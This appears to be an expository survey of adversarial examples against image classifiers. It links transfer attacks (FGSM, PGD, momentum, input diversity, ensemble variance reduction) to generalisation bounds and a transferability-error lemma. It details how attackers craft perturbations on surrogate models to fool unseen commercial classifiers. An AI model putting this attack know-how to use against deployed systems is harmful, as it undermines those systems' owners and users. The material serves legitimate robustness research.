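# Statistical learning theory and the transferability of adversarial examples

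## Adversarial examples, transfer attacks and generalisation bounds

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a fixed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. For example, an altered photograph may look the same as the original to a person, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the copy a different label. Such an example often works on other models too, including models its maker has never seen. Researchers call this transferability. It matters for security because an attacker with no access to a company's model can prepare the attack on a different model and submit the result. It is also odd, because two networks with different architectures and training data have no obvious reason to fail on the same altered picture.

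Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of when a rule that does well on a sample will also do well on cases outside it. Some recent work uses it to explain transferability, and readers of that work need to know the vocabulary of attacks and a few standard results about ordinary classifiers.

### How an attacker finds an adversarial example

Take a classifier $f$, an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and a loss $\ell(f(x),y)$, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. Training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make the loss small. An attacker leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the input to make the loss large. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, write the problem as

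$$x^{adv}=\arg\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ \ell(f(x'),y).$$

The search covers a ball of radius $\epsilon$ around the clean input, where the norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of a change. The maximum norm, a common choice for images, limits the change to each pixel value. Wang and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 16/255 in their benchmark, so no value changes by more than 16 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. If the classifier is robust around $x$, even the worst point in the ball keeps its label and the attack fails.

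An attacker searches the ball using the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction to push each pixel. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which treats the loss as linear near $x$ and takes one full step, $x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x\ell)$. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind and moves the point back into the ball whenever a step leaves it.

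This search works well when the attacker has access to the model's gradients. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The final losses for each image clustered tightly, with no outliers. Attacks are harder when the attacker cannot access the target model.

### Surrogate models and the discovery of transfer

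In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an adversarial example on a surrogate model that they can inspect, hoping that it also fools the target model. In the strict form of the attack, the attacker does not query the target until the adversarial example is finished. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial examples that the target mislabels. This includes images that the target would have mislabelled anyway, unless the evaluator removes them first.

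Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported both adversarial examples and their transfer between networks. They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, into two disjoint halves and trained small networks on each. Adversarial examples that always fooled a network trained on the first half fooled a network trained on the second half 5.9% of the time. Random noise of about the same size caused errors 2.4% of the time. This effect was weak, but it grew quickly with the size of the perturbations. When they increased the standard deviation of the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1, the error rate on the second network rose to 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

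Goodfellow and colleagues offered an early explanation of transfer. They argued that neural networks behave much like linear classifiers, which end up with similar weights when they learn from different subsets of the same data, so a perturbation that lines up with one set of weights will also line up with the other. Their evidence was partial. When a deep network and a shallow linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial example, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. A radial-basis-function network, which is much less linear, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases.

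Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, studied transfer beyond neural networks. A decision tree misclassified 87.42% of the examples crafted on a logistic regression model, whereas their neural network's error rate never exceeded 38.27%, whichever surrogate they used. They also fooled classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, at rates of 96.19% and 88.94% respectively. For those two attacks, they trained the surrogate on the labels the target returned for 800 queries, so they had some access to the target.

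Adversarial examples still often fail to transfer between models. Wang and colleagues crafted them on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, using I-FGSM, a ten-step relative of PGD. The examples fooled ResNet-50 99.6% of the time, another convolutional network (Inception-v3) 17.7% of the time, and a vision transformer, whose architecture is quite different, 7.5% of the time. Single-step FGSM fooled ResNet-50 only 49.2% of the time, but it fooled Inception-v3 32.8% of the time and the transformer 11.9% of the time. It also did better than I-FGSM on all twelve of the other models and defences in the comparison. The extra steps strengthened the attack on the surrogate, ResNet-50, but weakened it everywhere else, much as a classifier overfits when it is trained for too long on too little data.

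### Why a good score on the sample is not enough

Learning theory makes overfitting precise with two averages. Suppose that the data $(X_1,Y_1),\dots,(X_n,Y_n)$ are independent draws from an unknown distribution, and that the loss lies between 0 and 1. For a classifier $f$, the population risk and the empirical risk are

$$R(f)=\mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(X),Y)],\qquad r(f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f(X_i),Y_i).$$

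The population risk $R(f)$ is the expected loss of a classifier $f$ on a new case, and it cannot be computed without knowing the distribution. The empirical risk $r(f)$ is the average loss on the available data. The difference $R(f)-r(f)$ is the generalisation gap, and a classifier overfits when its empirical risk is low and its gap is large.

For one classifier chosen before anyone looks at the data, the gap is easy to control. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, derives from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on averages of independent quantities, that with probability at least $1-\delta$

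$$R(f)\le r(f)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

With 1,000 data points and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is about 0.039. It shrinks as $n$ grows because the points are independent, so their errors tend to cancel in the average. If all 1,000 points were copies of a single draw, their average would carry no more information than that draw, and the gap would be as wide as for $n=1$.

Hoeffding's inequality does not cover a trained classifier, because training selects the classifier by its score on the same data. If 1,024 people each independently guess the outcomes of ten coin tosses, the chance that at least one gets all ten right is about 63%. That person has an empirical risk of zero but a population risk of one half. This does not contradict the inequality, which applies to each guesser separately but not to one picked afterwards for having the best score.

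A usable bound must therefore hold for every candidate at once, so that it also holds for whichever one training selects. This requirement is called uniform convergence. For a finite set of $M$ candidates, adding up the $M$ probabilities of failure is enough, and this replaces $\ln(1/\delta)$ in the formula with $\ln(M/\delta)$. In Alquier's worked example, with 100 classifiers and 1,000 data points, the gap stays below 0.062 with 95% probability, so if the best classifier has an empirical risk of 0.26, its population risk is under 0.322.

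The logarithm is small for a hundred candidates, but neural networks come in far larger families. Alquier also considers a toy network with 100 hidden units, inputs of 10,000 pixels, and weights that can only be $+1$ or $-1$. There are $2^{1{,}000{,}100}$ such networks, and with 10,000 training images the formula bounds the gap at about 5.9. Theorists call such a bound vacuous because the risk cannot exceed 1 anyway.

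### Rademacher complexity

Counting candidate classifiers is crude because many of them behave almost identically on the data. Rademacher complexity measures how varied their behaviour on the sample is. Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer (2026), in *Mathematics of Data Science*, motivate it with a thought experiment. They split the sample at random into two halves and compare a classifier's average loss on the two halves. The difference is a rough estimate of the generalisation gap, and computing it amounts to giving each data point a random sign, plus for one half and minus for the other. They then look for the classifier in the class with the largest difference. A rich class will contain one that does badly on the plus points and well on the minus points, however the sample is split.

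Formally, let $\mathcal G$ contain one function $g(z)=\ell(f(x),y)$ for each classifier $f$ in the class, with $z=(x,y)$, and let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be independent signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. Then

$$\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)=\mathbb E\left[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(z_i)\right],$$

where the expectation runs over both the sample and the signs. A class with a single member has complexity zero, since random signs average out. The standard bound is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f$ in the class satisfies

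$$R(f)\le r(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_n(\mathcal G)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The opposite extreme from a class with a single member is a class whose losses can match any pattern of zeros and ones on the sample. For any draw of the signs, the best function in this class has loss 1 exactly where the sign is plus. On average, half the signs are plus, so the complexity is 1/2. The bound includes twice the complexity, which is already 1, the maximum loss, so the bound is vacuous.

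Bandeira and colleagues use independence twice in their proof. First, replacing one data point changes the largest gap in the class by at most $1/n$, and for independent points this keeps the largest gap close to its average. Second, to bound the average, they introduce a hypothetical second sample from the same distribution. Swapping a real point with its counterpart in the second sample leaves the joint distribution unchanged, so the terms of the sum can be multiplied by random signs without changing its expectation. The complexity of the class then bounds this expectation.

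Linear functions show how the quantity behaves. Consider all functions $x\mapsto\langle w,x\rangle$ with weights of norm at most $C$, on inputs of norm at most $B$. For given signs, the best $w$ points in the direction of the signed sum $\sum_i\sigma_i x_i$, and the supremum equals $C/n$ times the length of that sum. When one squares the length and averages over the signs, all the cross terms vanish and only $\sum_i\|x_i\|^2\le nB^2$ remains. The average length is therefore at most $B\sqrt n$, and

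$$\mathfrak R_n\le\frac{BC}{\sqrt n}.$$

With $B=1$ and $C=5$, this gives 0.5 for 100 data points and 0.05 for 10,000. The input dimension does not appear in the formula.

To turn this into a bound on the error rate, Bandeira and colleagues use a margin $\gamma$, the amount by which a classifier's score must favour the correct answer for that answer to count as safe. For two classes, the probability of error is at most the average margin loss on the sample, plus a complexity term $2BC/(\gamma\sqrt n)$, plus $3\sqrt{\ln(2/\delta)/(2n)}$. Suppose a classifier achieves a margin of at least 1 on all 10,000 training points, so the first term is zero. With $\delta=0.05$, the other two terms are 0.10 and 0.04, so the true error rate is at most about 14%. With 100 points, the complexity term alone is 1.

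Such formulas give only an upper bound on the generalisation gap, so a small value guarantees a small gap but a large value leaves its size unknown. They therefore don't support the full conclusion that *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) calls "tempting", that functions with small weights are easy to learn and functions with large weights are hard.

### PAC-Bayes bounds

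Another family of results replaces the single trained classifier by a probability distribution $\rho$ over classifiers. Before seeing the data, the analyst fixes a reference distribution $\pi$, the prior. The bound then holds for every $\rho$ at once, including one that depends on the data, and the penalty grows with the distance between $\rho$ and the prior. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". A version due to David McAllester, which Alquier states for a loss that is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

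$$\mathbb E_{f\sim\rho}[R(f)]\le\mathbb E_{f\sim\rho}[r(f)]+\sqrt{\frac{KL(\rho\,\|\,\pi)+\ln\frac1\delta+\frac52\ln n+8}{2n-1}}.$$

Here $KL$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions coincide and grows as $\rho$ puts more weight where $\pi$ has little. If $\pi$ is uniform over $M$ classifiers and $\rho$ puts all its weight on one, the divergence is $\ln M$, as before. But the formula also works for infinite classes. If both distributions are Gaussians of equal width $\sigma$ over a network's weights, the divergence is the squared distance between their centres divided by $2\sigma^2$, so the penalty grows as training moves the network further from the prior. With 10,000 data points and $\delta=0.05$, the penalty is about 0.065 for a divergence of 50 and about 0.50 for a divergence of 5,000. In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used bounds of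 this type to obtain guarantees below 1 for practical neural networks, which Alquier calls "a remarkable achievement".

All of these results concern how a classifier performs on new data. An attacker instead needs an altered input that works on new models, and has only a few surrogate models as a sample. In *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ask whether the same mathematics can predict when an attack that uses several surrogates will transfer to models the attacker has never seen. The altered input would take the place of the trained classifier, and the surrogates would take the place of the data.

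## The analogy between training a model and crafting an attack

Training searches for weights $w$ that make the average loss over $n$ data points small, and an attack on $N$ surrogates $f_1,\dots,f_N$ searches for an input $x'$ that makes their average loss large:

$$\min_{w}\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(f_w(x_i),y_i)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{\|x'-x\|\le\epsilon}\ \frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N \ell(f_j(x'),y).$$

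Apart from the change of sign and the limit $\epsilon$, these are the same problem with the parameters and the data swapped.

| Training a classifier | Crafting an adversarial example |
|---|---|
| Weights | Perturbed input |
| Training set | Surrogate models |
| Test set | Unseen target models |
| Underfitting: high error even on the training set | The example often fails on its own surrogates |
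| Overfitting: low training error, high test error | The example fools its surrogates but does not transfer |
| Data augmentation | Extra surrogates derived from existing ones |

### Where the analogy came from

Attacks on several surrogates at once came before the analogy. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, hypothesised that an image which fools several models is more likely to fool another, but they did not compare crafting such an image to training a model. They took five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and attacked each one with examples crafted on the other four. The attacked network labelled at most 6% of the examples correctly. When they crafted examples on a single network, the other networks labelled between 5% and 39% correctly, even though the perturbations were larger.

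In the closing discussion of *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017), Dong, Liao and colleagues compared crafting an adversarial example to training a model. They had already found that momentum and ensembles improve transfer, and they used the analogy to explain why. Momentum and extra data usually help a trained model generalise, so momentum and extra models should help an adversarial example transfer. They expected other training techniques to help too. Their method won both attack contests at NIPS 2017. The competition report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), also uses the word "generalize" for an example that fools models outside the ensemble.

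Lin, Song and colleagues (2019) used this remark to design attacks in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks*. They credit Dong and colleagues with the link between transfer and generalisation, and state the first three correspondences in the table. People improve generalisation with better optimisers and data augmentation, so Lin and colleagues looked for a counterpart to each for crafting attacks.

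### Momentum and look-ahead

I-FGSM, the basic iterative attack, uses only the gradient at the current point. Dong and colleagues' momentum version, MI-FGSM, keeps a running total $g$ of the gradients so far:

$$g_{t+1}=\mu\, g_t+\frac{\nabla_x\ell(f(x_t),y)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(f(x_t),y)\|_1},\qquad x_{t+1}=x_t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1}).$$

The step size $\alpha$ is $\epsilon$ divided by the number of steps, and $\mu$ sets how much of the old total carries over. Dividing by the $\ell_1$ norm, the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, keeps a single large gradient from dominating. The attack reduces to I-FGSM when $\mu=0$ and follows the plain sum of all the normalised gradients when $\mu=1$, which was roughly the best setting in Dong and colleagues' tests.

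Suppose the gradient at one pixel alternates between $+3$ and $-1$ for ten steps. I-FGSM moves the pixel up five times and down five times, so it ends where it began. The running total goes 3, 2, 5, 4, 7 and so on, never turning negative, so MI-FGSM moves the pixel up every time until it reaches the limit.

Dong and colleagues argue that this should reduce overfitting because different networks learn similar decision boundaries, but each also has exceptional regions of its own. An attack that follows only the latest gradient easily gets stuck in one of these regions. Liu and colleagues had plotted an example in which VGG-16, an older convolutional network, had a small hole inside the region where it recognised a picture of an anemone fish. The other four networks had no such hole, so an adversarial example inside it would fool VGG-16 alone. A direction that persists over many steps is less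 likely to lead into such a hole.

The original results fit this account. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM both fooled the surrogate every time, but momentum raised the success rate on the related model Inception-v4 from 22.8% to 48.8%. As the number of steps grew from one to ten, I-FGSM's success rate on unseen models fell steadily, while MI-FGSM largely kept its success rate.

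However, Dong and colleagues also mention a more mundane explanation. Steadier steps leave more pixels at the limit, as in the example above, so the overall perturbation is larger at the same $\epsilon$. A comparison at equal $\epsilon$ cannot separate this effect from better generalisation.

Nesterov's accelerated gradient is a variant of momentum that computes the gradient at the point where the accumulated momentum is about to carry the search. Lin and colleagues' attack, NI-FGSM, does this by replacing $x_t$ inside the gradient with $x_t+\alpha\mu g_t$. If the momentum is about to overshoot, the gradient at the new point can correct it a step earlier. Lin and colleagues expect this to help the attack escape poor local maxima.

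The case for Nesterov is weaker than the case for momentum. Nesterov mainly helps training by speeding up convergence, but I-FGSM already reaches nearly 100% success on the surrogate. The printed formula also makes the look-ahead too small. The absolute entries of each normalised gradient add up to 1, so with $\mu=1$ those of $g_t$ add up to at most $t$. With ten steps of 1.6 brightness levels each, the look-ahead changes the 268,203 values of a 299-by-299 colour image by less than 16 levels in total, so the gradient there is practically the gradient at $x_t$. A real look-ahead needs a different normalisation, such as dividing by the mean absolute entry instead of the sum.

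### From data augmentation to model augmentation

Data augmentation enlarges a training set with altered copies of its examples, such as cropped or rotated photographs, which keep their labels. *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) bases an attack on this technique. At each step, with probability $p$, the attack resizes the image to a random size and randomly pads it with zeros. It then computes the gradient of $\ell(f(T(x_t)),y)$, where $T$ is the transformation.

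In the analogy, the image corresponds to the weights and the models to the training data, so an attacker who wants more data needs more models. Transforming the image supplies them without changing the original models. Lin and colleagues point out that a model applied to a transformed image is equivalent to a new model, $f'(x)=f(T(x))$, applied to the original image. They call this model augmentation, and they require $T$ to leave the loss roughly unchanged, much as cropping a training image should leave its label unchanged.

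Their own transformation dims the image. It divides all the pixel values by powers of two, and the attack maximises the average loss over $m$ copies:

$$\frac1m\sum_{i=0}^{m-1}\ell\!\left(f(x'/2^i),y\right).$$

Lin and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of 1,000 images by factors up to 2 and found that the average loss of four networks stayed roughly constant for factors between 0.1 and 1.3. Their attack uses five copies of each image, and the dimmest, at one sixteenth of the original brightness, falls just outside that range. They do not know why networks tolerate dimming so well, but suspect batch normalisation, a component that rescales the signals inside a network.

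*Admix* (2021) draws on mixup, a family of training methods that blend pairs of images. Before computing the gradient, the attack adds a small fraction $\eta$ of an image $z$ from another category to the input $x'$, so the loss is roughly $\ell(f(x'+\eta z),y)$. The perturbation then has to fool the model even as the added image varies.

All three methods rest on the same reasoning. Resizing, dimming or blending an image tends to defeat a perturbation that depends on how one network responds to an exact pattern of pixels. Gradients from many altered copies of the image favour perturbations that survive such changes. It is a further assumption that these perturbations also work on other networks, and only experiments can support it.

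These techniques improved transfer in early experiments. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and Inception-v4 as the target, Xie and colleagues measured a transfer success rate of 14.8% for I-FGSM, 35.5% with input diversity, and 63.9% with both input diversity and momentum, while success on the surrogate stayed at 99.9%. On the same pair, Lin and colleagues raised the transfer success rate of NI-FGSM from 52.6% to 76.0% by adding dimmed copies of the image.

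### Variance reduction

Training usually estimates the gradient from small random batches of data, and the estimates are noisy. Variance-reduction methods correct each estimate with a stored reference gradient. Two attacks are based on this idea.

*Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning* (2021) applies it to a single surrogate. It defines the gradient variance at a point as

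$$V(x)=\mathbb E_{x'}\,[\nabla\ell(f(x'),y)]-\nabla\ell(f(x),y),$$

where $x'$ ranges over a neighbourhood of $x$. Despite its name, $V$ is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense. The attack then uses $\nabla\ell(f(x_t),y)+V(x_{t-1})$ wherever MI-FGSM would use the plain gradient. If $V$ changes little from one step to the next, this sum is close to the average gradient around $x_t$. Averaging smooths out any ripple in the loss that is narrower than the neighbourhood, and such ripples are plausibly quirks of one set of weights.

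Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, apply variance reduction across models. They found that different networks push the same image in very different directions, and they argue that an attack which simply averages the networks overfits the ensemble. Their attack, SVRE, first computes the average gradient $\bar g$ over all $K$ surrogates at the current point $x_t$. It then takes $4K$ trial steps from there, each with one randomly chosen surrogate $k$ and the corrected gradient

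$$\tilde g=\nabla\ell(f_k(\tilde x),y)-\big(\nabla\ell(f_k(x_t),y)-\bar g\big),$$

where $\tilde x$ is the current trial point. The bracket is the amount by which surrogate $k$ deviated from the average at $x_t$, and subtracting it removes most of that model's peculiarity while $\tilde x$ is still close to $x_t$. If the ensemble averages losses, the bracket is zero on average over $k$, so $\tilde g$ remains an unbiased estimate of the average gradient at $\tilde x$. The gradients accumulated over the trial steps then determine the real step.

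The analogy with training is weak here. Variance reduction is useful on a large dataset because a pass over all the data is slow. Xiong and colleagues attack three surrogates at a time, so computing the exact average takes only three gradients, and the ordinary ensemble attack has no sampling noise to remove. Their method, SVRE, creates noise by picking one model at a time and then corrects for it. Any gain over the ordinary attack must come from something else, such as the extra trial steps.

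### How well the gains hold up

In February 2026, Wang and colleagues published a benchmark that reran these attacks under common settings, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. Their averages include ResNet-50 itself, but the averages below cover only the other twelve models and defences. The three augmentation attacks run on top of MI-FGSM.

| Attack | Source in training | Average success rate |
|---|---|---|
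| I-FGSM | Gradient descent | 21.7% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | Nesterov look-ahead | 35.0% |
| Dimmed copies | Data augmentation | 43.5% |
| Input diversity | Data augmentation | 45.6% |
| MI-FGSM with variance tuning | Variance reduction | 48.8% |
| Admix | Mixup | 53.0% |

Momentum and augmentation pass this test. Input diversity gives the most improvement for the computation it uses, since it needs only one gradient per step, as MI-FGSM does, whereas dimmed copies and variance tuning need several. More elaborate augmentation improves transfer much more. OPS, an attack that combines transformations with random perturbations, averages 90.4%. The strongest attack that modifies only the gradient searches for flat regions of the loss in input space and reaches 75.7%.

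Better optimisers have added less. Nesterov's look-ahead improves on momentum by two points. Lin and colleagues suggested trying Adam, a very common optimiser in deep learning, but an attack built on it averages 31.0%, below plain momentum. That attack also replaces the sign function, so the comparison does not isolate Adam's effect. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) is a recent attempt to find a better optimiser.

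In Wang and colleagues' results, SVRE shows no gain over the plain ensemble attack. With four convolutional networks as surrogates, it averages 51.4% on the nine other models and defences, against 52.2% for the plain attack. They nevertheless list it among the methods that outperform plain averaging.

The averages also don't show how little the choice of attack matters against the benchmark's adversarially trained model, which was trained on adversarial examples to resist them. All seven attacks in the table score between 39.7% and 41.9% on this model.

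### When input diversity hurts

The single-surrogate results above come from a standard ResNet-50. *The Scissors Effect* (Jiang and Chen, 2026) changed the surrogate while keeping the attack and the targets fixed. It ran MI-FGSM on 1,000 ImageNet images, with and without input diversity (random resizing and padding), and tested the results on four unseen networks. Input diversity raised the average success rate from 44.0% to 58.6% when the surrogate was a standard ResNet-50, but lowered it from 76.0% to 65.7% when the surrogate was adversarially trained. The adversarially trained surrogate still had the higher success rate, but anyone who leaves input diversity on by default will underestimate how well its attacks transfer, and so overestimate how safe the target is.

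Very light adversarial training is enough to reverse the effect of input diversity against some targets. Jiang and Chen compared ResNet-50 networks that differ only in the size of the perturbations used in their training. Against the transformer Swin-B, input diversity added 13.0 points for the standard network, but removed 5.5 points at a training limit of 0.5/255 and 12.5 points at 2/255. Against a second transformer, it was clearly harmful only at limits of 2/255 and above.

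Jiang and Chen explain this as a trade-off between bias and variance. Random transformations help by averaging out noise in the gradient, but hurt by turning it away from its original direction. They measured both effects and found that the change of direction was similar for standard and robust surrogates. Averaging over twenty random transformations gave a less noisy direction than a single plain gradient for all six standard surrogates, but a noisier one for eight of the nine robust surrogates. The gradients of those eight had little noise to begin with, so the transformations mostly added noise. Resizing caused most of the harm, at 9.7 points, compared with 2.3 for shifting the image.

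The same can happen in training, where augmentation helps a model that would otherwise overfit but can harm one that would not. Lin and colleagues' condition on $T$ does not prevent this, because it concerns only the loss, and two models can have the same loss on an image while their gradients point in different directions.

The effect is several times smaller on the 32-by-32 images of CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more classes, it is within 1.5 points of zero and its direction does not hold. The explanation also does not fit the ResNet-50 trained against the largest perturbations, 8/255. This network's gradients are as noisy as those of a standard network, so input diversity should help, but the attack does 6.6 points worse with it.

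### A heuristic is not a theorem

The analogy gave researchers methods to try, and several worked. That is a good record for a heuristic, but it does not prove that the next method borrowed from training will work, and a generalisation bound would not justify most of these methods. A uniform bound covers every input in the ball at once, so it assigns the same penalty to an example found by I-FGSM as to one found by MI-FGSM, even if the second transfers twice as often.

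Such bounds control the average loss over the surrogates, and practice departs from this too. Dong and colleagues compared three ways to combine surrogates in MI-FGSM, and averaging the losses gave the lowest success rate on each of four held-out networks. Averaging the logits, the raw scores that a network converts into probabilities, gave the highest. On Inception-v3, the success rate was 81.9% with averaged losses and 87.9% with averaged logits.

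A correct theorem can also give poor predictions. Jiang and Chen proved that, in a simplified linear model, input diversity helps when the gradient is noisy enough and hurts otherwise. But a threshold they calculated from a related version of that model correctly predicted whether input diversity would help or hurt for only two of seven new surrogates.

Turning the analogy into a theorem about transfer requires a probability distribution over models, with surrogates drawn independently from it and targets drawn from the same distribution. Yao and colleagues start from such a distribution and bound the transferability error, which is how much less transferable an example is than the most transferable one within the perturbation limit. Real attacks fit none of these assumptions well.

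Attackers have far fewer surrogates than a classifier has training images. Xiong and colleagues used three surrogates and Lin and colleagues four, whereas a classifier might have a million training images. Even for an input fixed in advance, with a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality allows a gap of 0.61 between the average loss on four surrogates and the expected loss, at 95% confidence. Reducing the gap to 0.05 would take about 600 surrogates. The attacker instead adjusts hundreds of thousands of pixel values to suit those four models. Model augmentation adds terms to the average, but all the copies of a network share its weights, so they help less than the same number of separately trained networks.

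The surrogates are also not independent. Four of the eight networks in Dong and colleagues' winning entry for untargeted attacks were versions of Inception-v3, and public ImageNet models learn from the same photographs. Related networks do not necessarily have similar gradients. Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of their five networks were nearly perpendicular, although three of the five were ResNets. But networks with similar architectures or training data may share weaknesses that an unrelated target lacks. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker should therefore prefer more diverse surrogates.

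The target models may come from a different distribution than the surrogates. Dong and colleagues attacked a held-out standard network by running MI-FGSM on the averaged logits of three others, and succeeded 69.6% to 87.9% of the time. Against held-out adversarially trained networks, the range was 23.3% to 40.3%, even though two of the six surrogates were also adversarially trained. A company can also retrain its model in response to known attacks, whereas a test set does not react to the classifier. Still, some attacks work when the shift is large. Liu and colleagues submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial service whose model, training data and labels were unknown to them. Of the examples they had crafted on an ensemble to imitate a chosen class, 76% made the service return labels unrelated to the picture.

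If the target models are the test set, as the analogy suggests, a study with 1,000 images and four targets has only four test points. For this reason, Jiang and Chen calculated an interval by resampling their four targets instead of their images. Among images that each target normally classifies correctly, the average drop from input diversity for the robust surrogate was 12.1 points, with a 95% interval from 7.2 to 16.9.

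## Transferability error: the gap to the most transferable example

Yao and colleagues begin with a family of classifiers $f(\theta;\cdot)$, where $\theta$ stands for a network's weights. They treat training as a random draw of $\theta$ from a distribution $\mathcal P_\Theta$. An attacker who trains $N$ surrogates draws $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$, and the target is another draw. For an adversarial example $z=(x,y)$, which consists of a perturbed input $x$ and its correct label $y$, the population risk and the empirical risk are

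$$L_P(z)=\mathbb E_{\theta\sim\mathcal P_\Theta}\,[\ell(f(\theta;x),y)],\qquad L_E(z)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell(f(\theta_i;x),y).$$

These are the two risks of a classifier with models in place of data, except that the attacker wants both to be large.

The most transferable example, $z^*$, has the highest population risk of all inputs within distance $\epsilon$ of the clean one. The attacker cannot compute $L_P$, so they maximise $L_E$ and usually end up with a different example, $z$. The transferability error is the resulting loss of transferability:

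$$TE(z,\epsilon)=L_P(z^*)-L_P(z).$$

The error is never negative, and it is zero when no example within the limit transfers better than $z$. Its counterpart in learning theory is the excess risk, which is how much worse a trained classifier does than the best classifier in its class. The transferability error differs from the generalisation gap, which compares an example's success on the surrogates with its success on all models. An example that fools 10% of the surrogates and 10% of all models has no generalisation gap, but its transferability error is large if another example within the limit would fool 90% of all models.

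### The factor-of-two lemma

Yao and colleagues bound the error by the largest gap between the two risks:

$$TE(z,\epsilon)\le 2\,\sup_{z'}\,|L_P(z')-L_E(z')|.$$

To prove this, add and subtract the empirical risks of $z$ and $z^*$, which splits the error into three brackets:

$$TE(z,\epsilon)=\big[L_P(z^*)-L_E(z^*)\big]+\big[L_E(z^*)-L_E(z)\big]+\big[L_E(z)-L_P(z)\big].$$

The proof uses the attack only in the middle bracket. The attacker chose $z$ to maximise $L_E$ within the limit, and $z^*$ is also within the limit, so $L_E(z^*)\le L_E(z)$. The middle bracket is therefore zero or negative, and dropping it cannot make the sum smaller. Each of the other two brackets is a gap between $L_P$ and $L_E$ at a single point, so their sum is at most twice the largest gap.

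Yao and colleagues take the largest gap over all inputs. Since both $z$ and $z^*$ lie within distance $\epsilon$ of the clean input, it is enough to take the largest gap within that distance, which gives a tighter bound. The factor of two accounts for two possible errors, since the surrogates can underestimate how well $z^*$ transfers and overestimate how well $z$ does.

The proof uses no probability, so the lemma holds for any list of surrogates, however the attacker obtained them. Assumptions about how the attacker draws the surrogates matter only in a separate theorem, which shows that the largest gap is small.

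### An example with ten models

Suppose the distribution consists of ten equally likely models, and the loss is 1 when an example fools a model and 0 otherwise. The attacker has two of the ten models as surrogates and can choose among three perturbations.

| Perturbation | Models fooled | $L_P$ | Surrogates fooled | $L_E$ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 of 10 | 0.6 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
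| B | 8 of 10 | 0.8 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 3 of 10 | 0.3 | 0 of 2 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

The attacker picks A, but B is the most transferable, so the error is $0.8-0.6=0.2$. The largest gap is 0.4, so the lemma gives a bound of $2\times0.4=0.8$. The three brackets in the proof are 0.3, −0.5 and 0.4. Dropping the −0.5 raises the total from 0.2 to 0.7, and replacing the 0.3 with the largest gap raises it to 0.8. Most of the slack comes from dropping the −0.5, which reflects how much better A did than B on the surrogates.

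With only ten models, $L_P$ also includes the surrogates. Among the eight models that the attacker has not seen, A fools four and B fools seven, so choosing A instead of B lowers the fraction of unseen models fooled by 0.375. This problem does not arise when the distribution is continuous, because any finite set of surrogates then has probability zero.

### Attacks that stop short of the maximum

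The lemma assumes that the attacker finds the maximum of $L_E$, but an attack that follows gradients can stop at a local maximum. Suppose the attacker in the example has all ten models as surrogates. Then $L_E$ equals $L_P$ everywhere and the largest gap is zero, so by the lemma the error is zero if the attacker finds the maximum. If the search stops at C instead, the error is 0.5.

Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, give a simple example of a search that gets stuck. Their loss has a low peak and a high peak in two dimensions, and the attacker maximizes the loss minus a penalty for moving away from the starting point, instead of facing a hard limit. They ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent from $(-1,1)$, and the search settled near the low peak, where the loss minus the penalty is about 126. A second search, from $(1,-1)$, settled near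 the high peak. The first search would have scored about 415 there, even with the larger penalty for the longer move.

It is easy to repair the lemma. If the attack gets within $\eta$ of the highest possible empirical risk, the middle bracket is at most $\eta$, so

$$TE(z,\epsilon)\le 2\,\sup_{z'}\,|L_P(z')-L_E(z')|+\eta.$$

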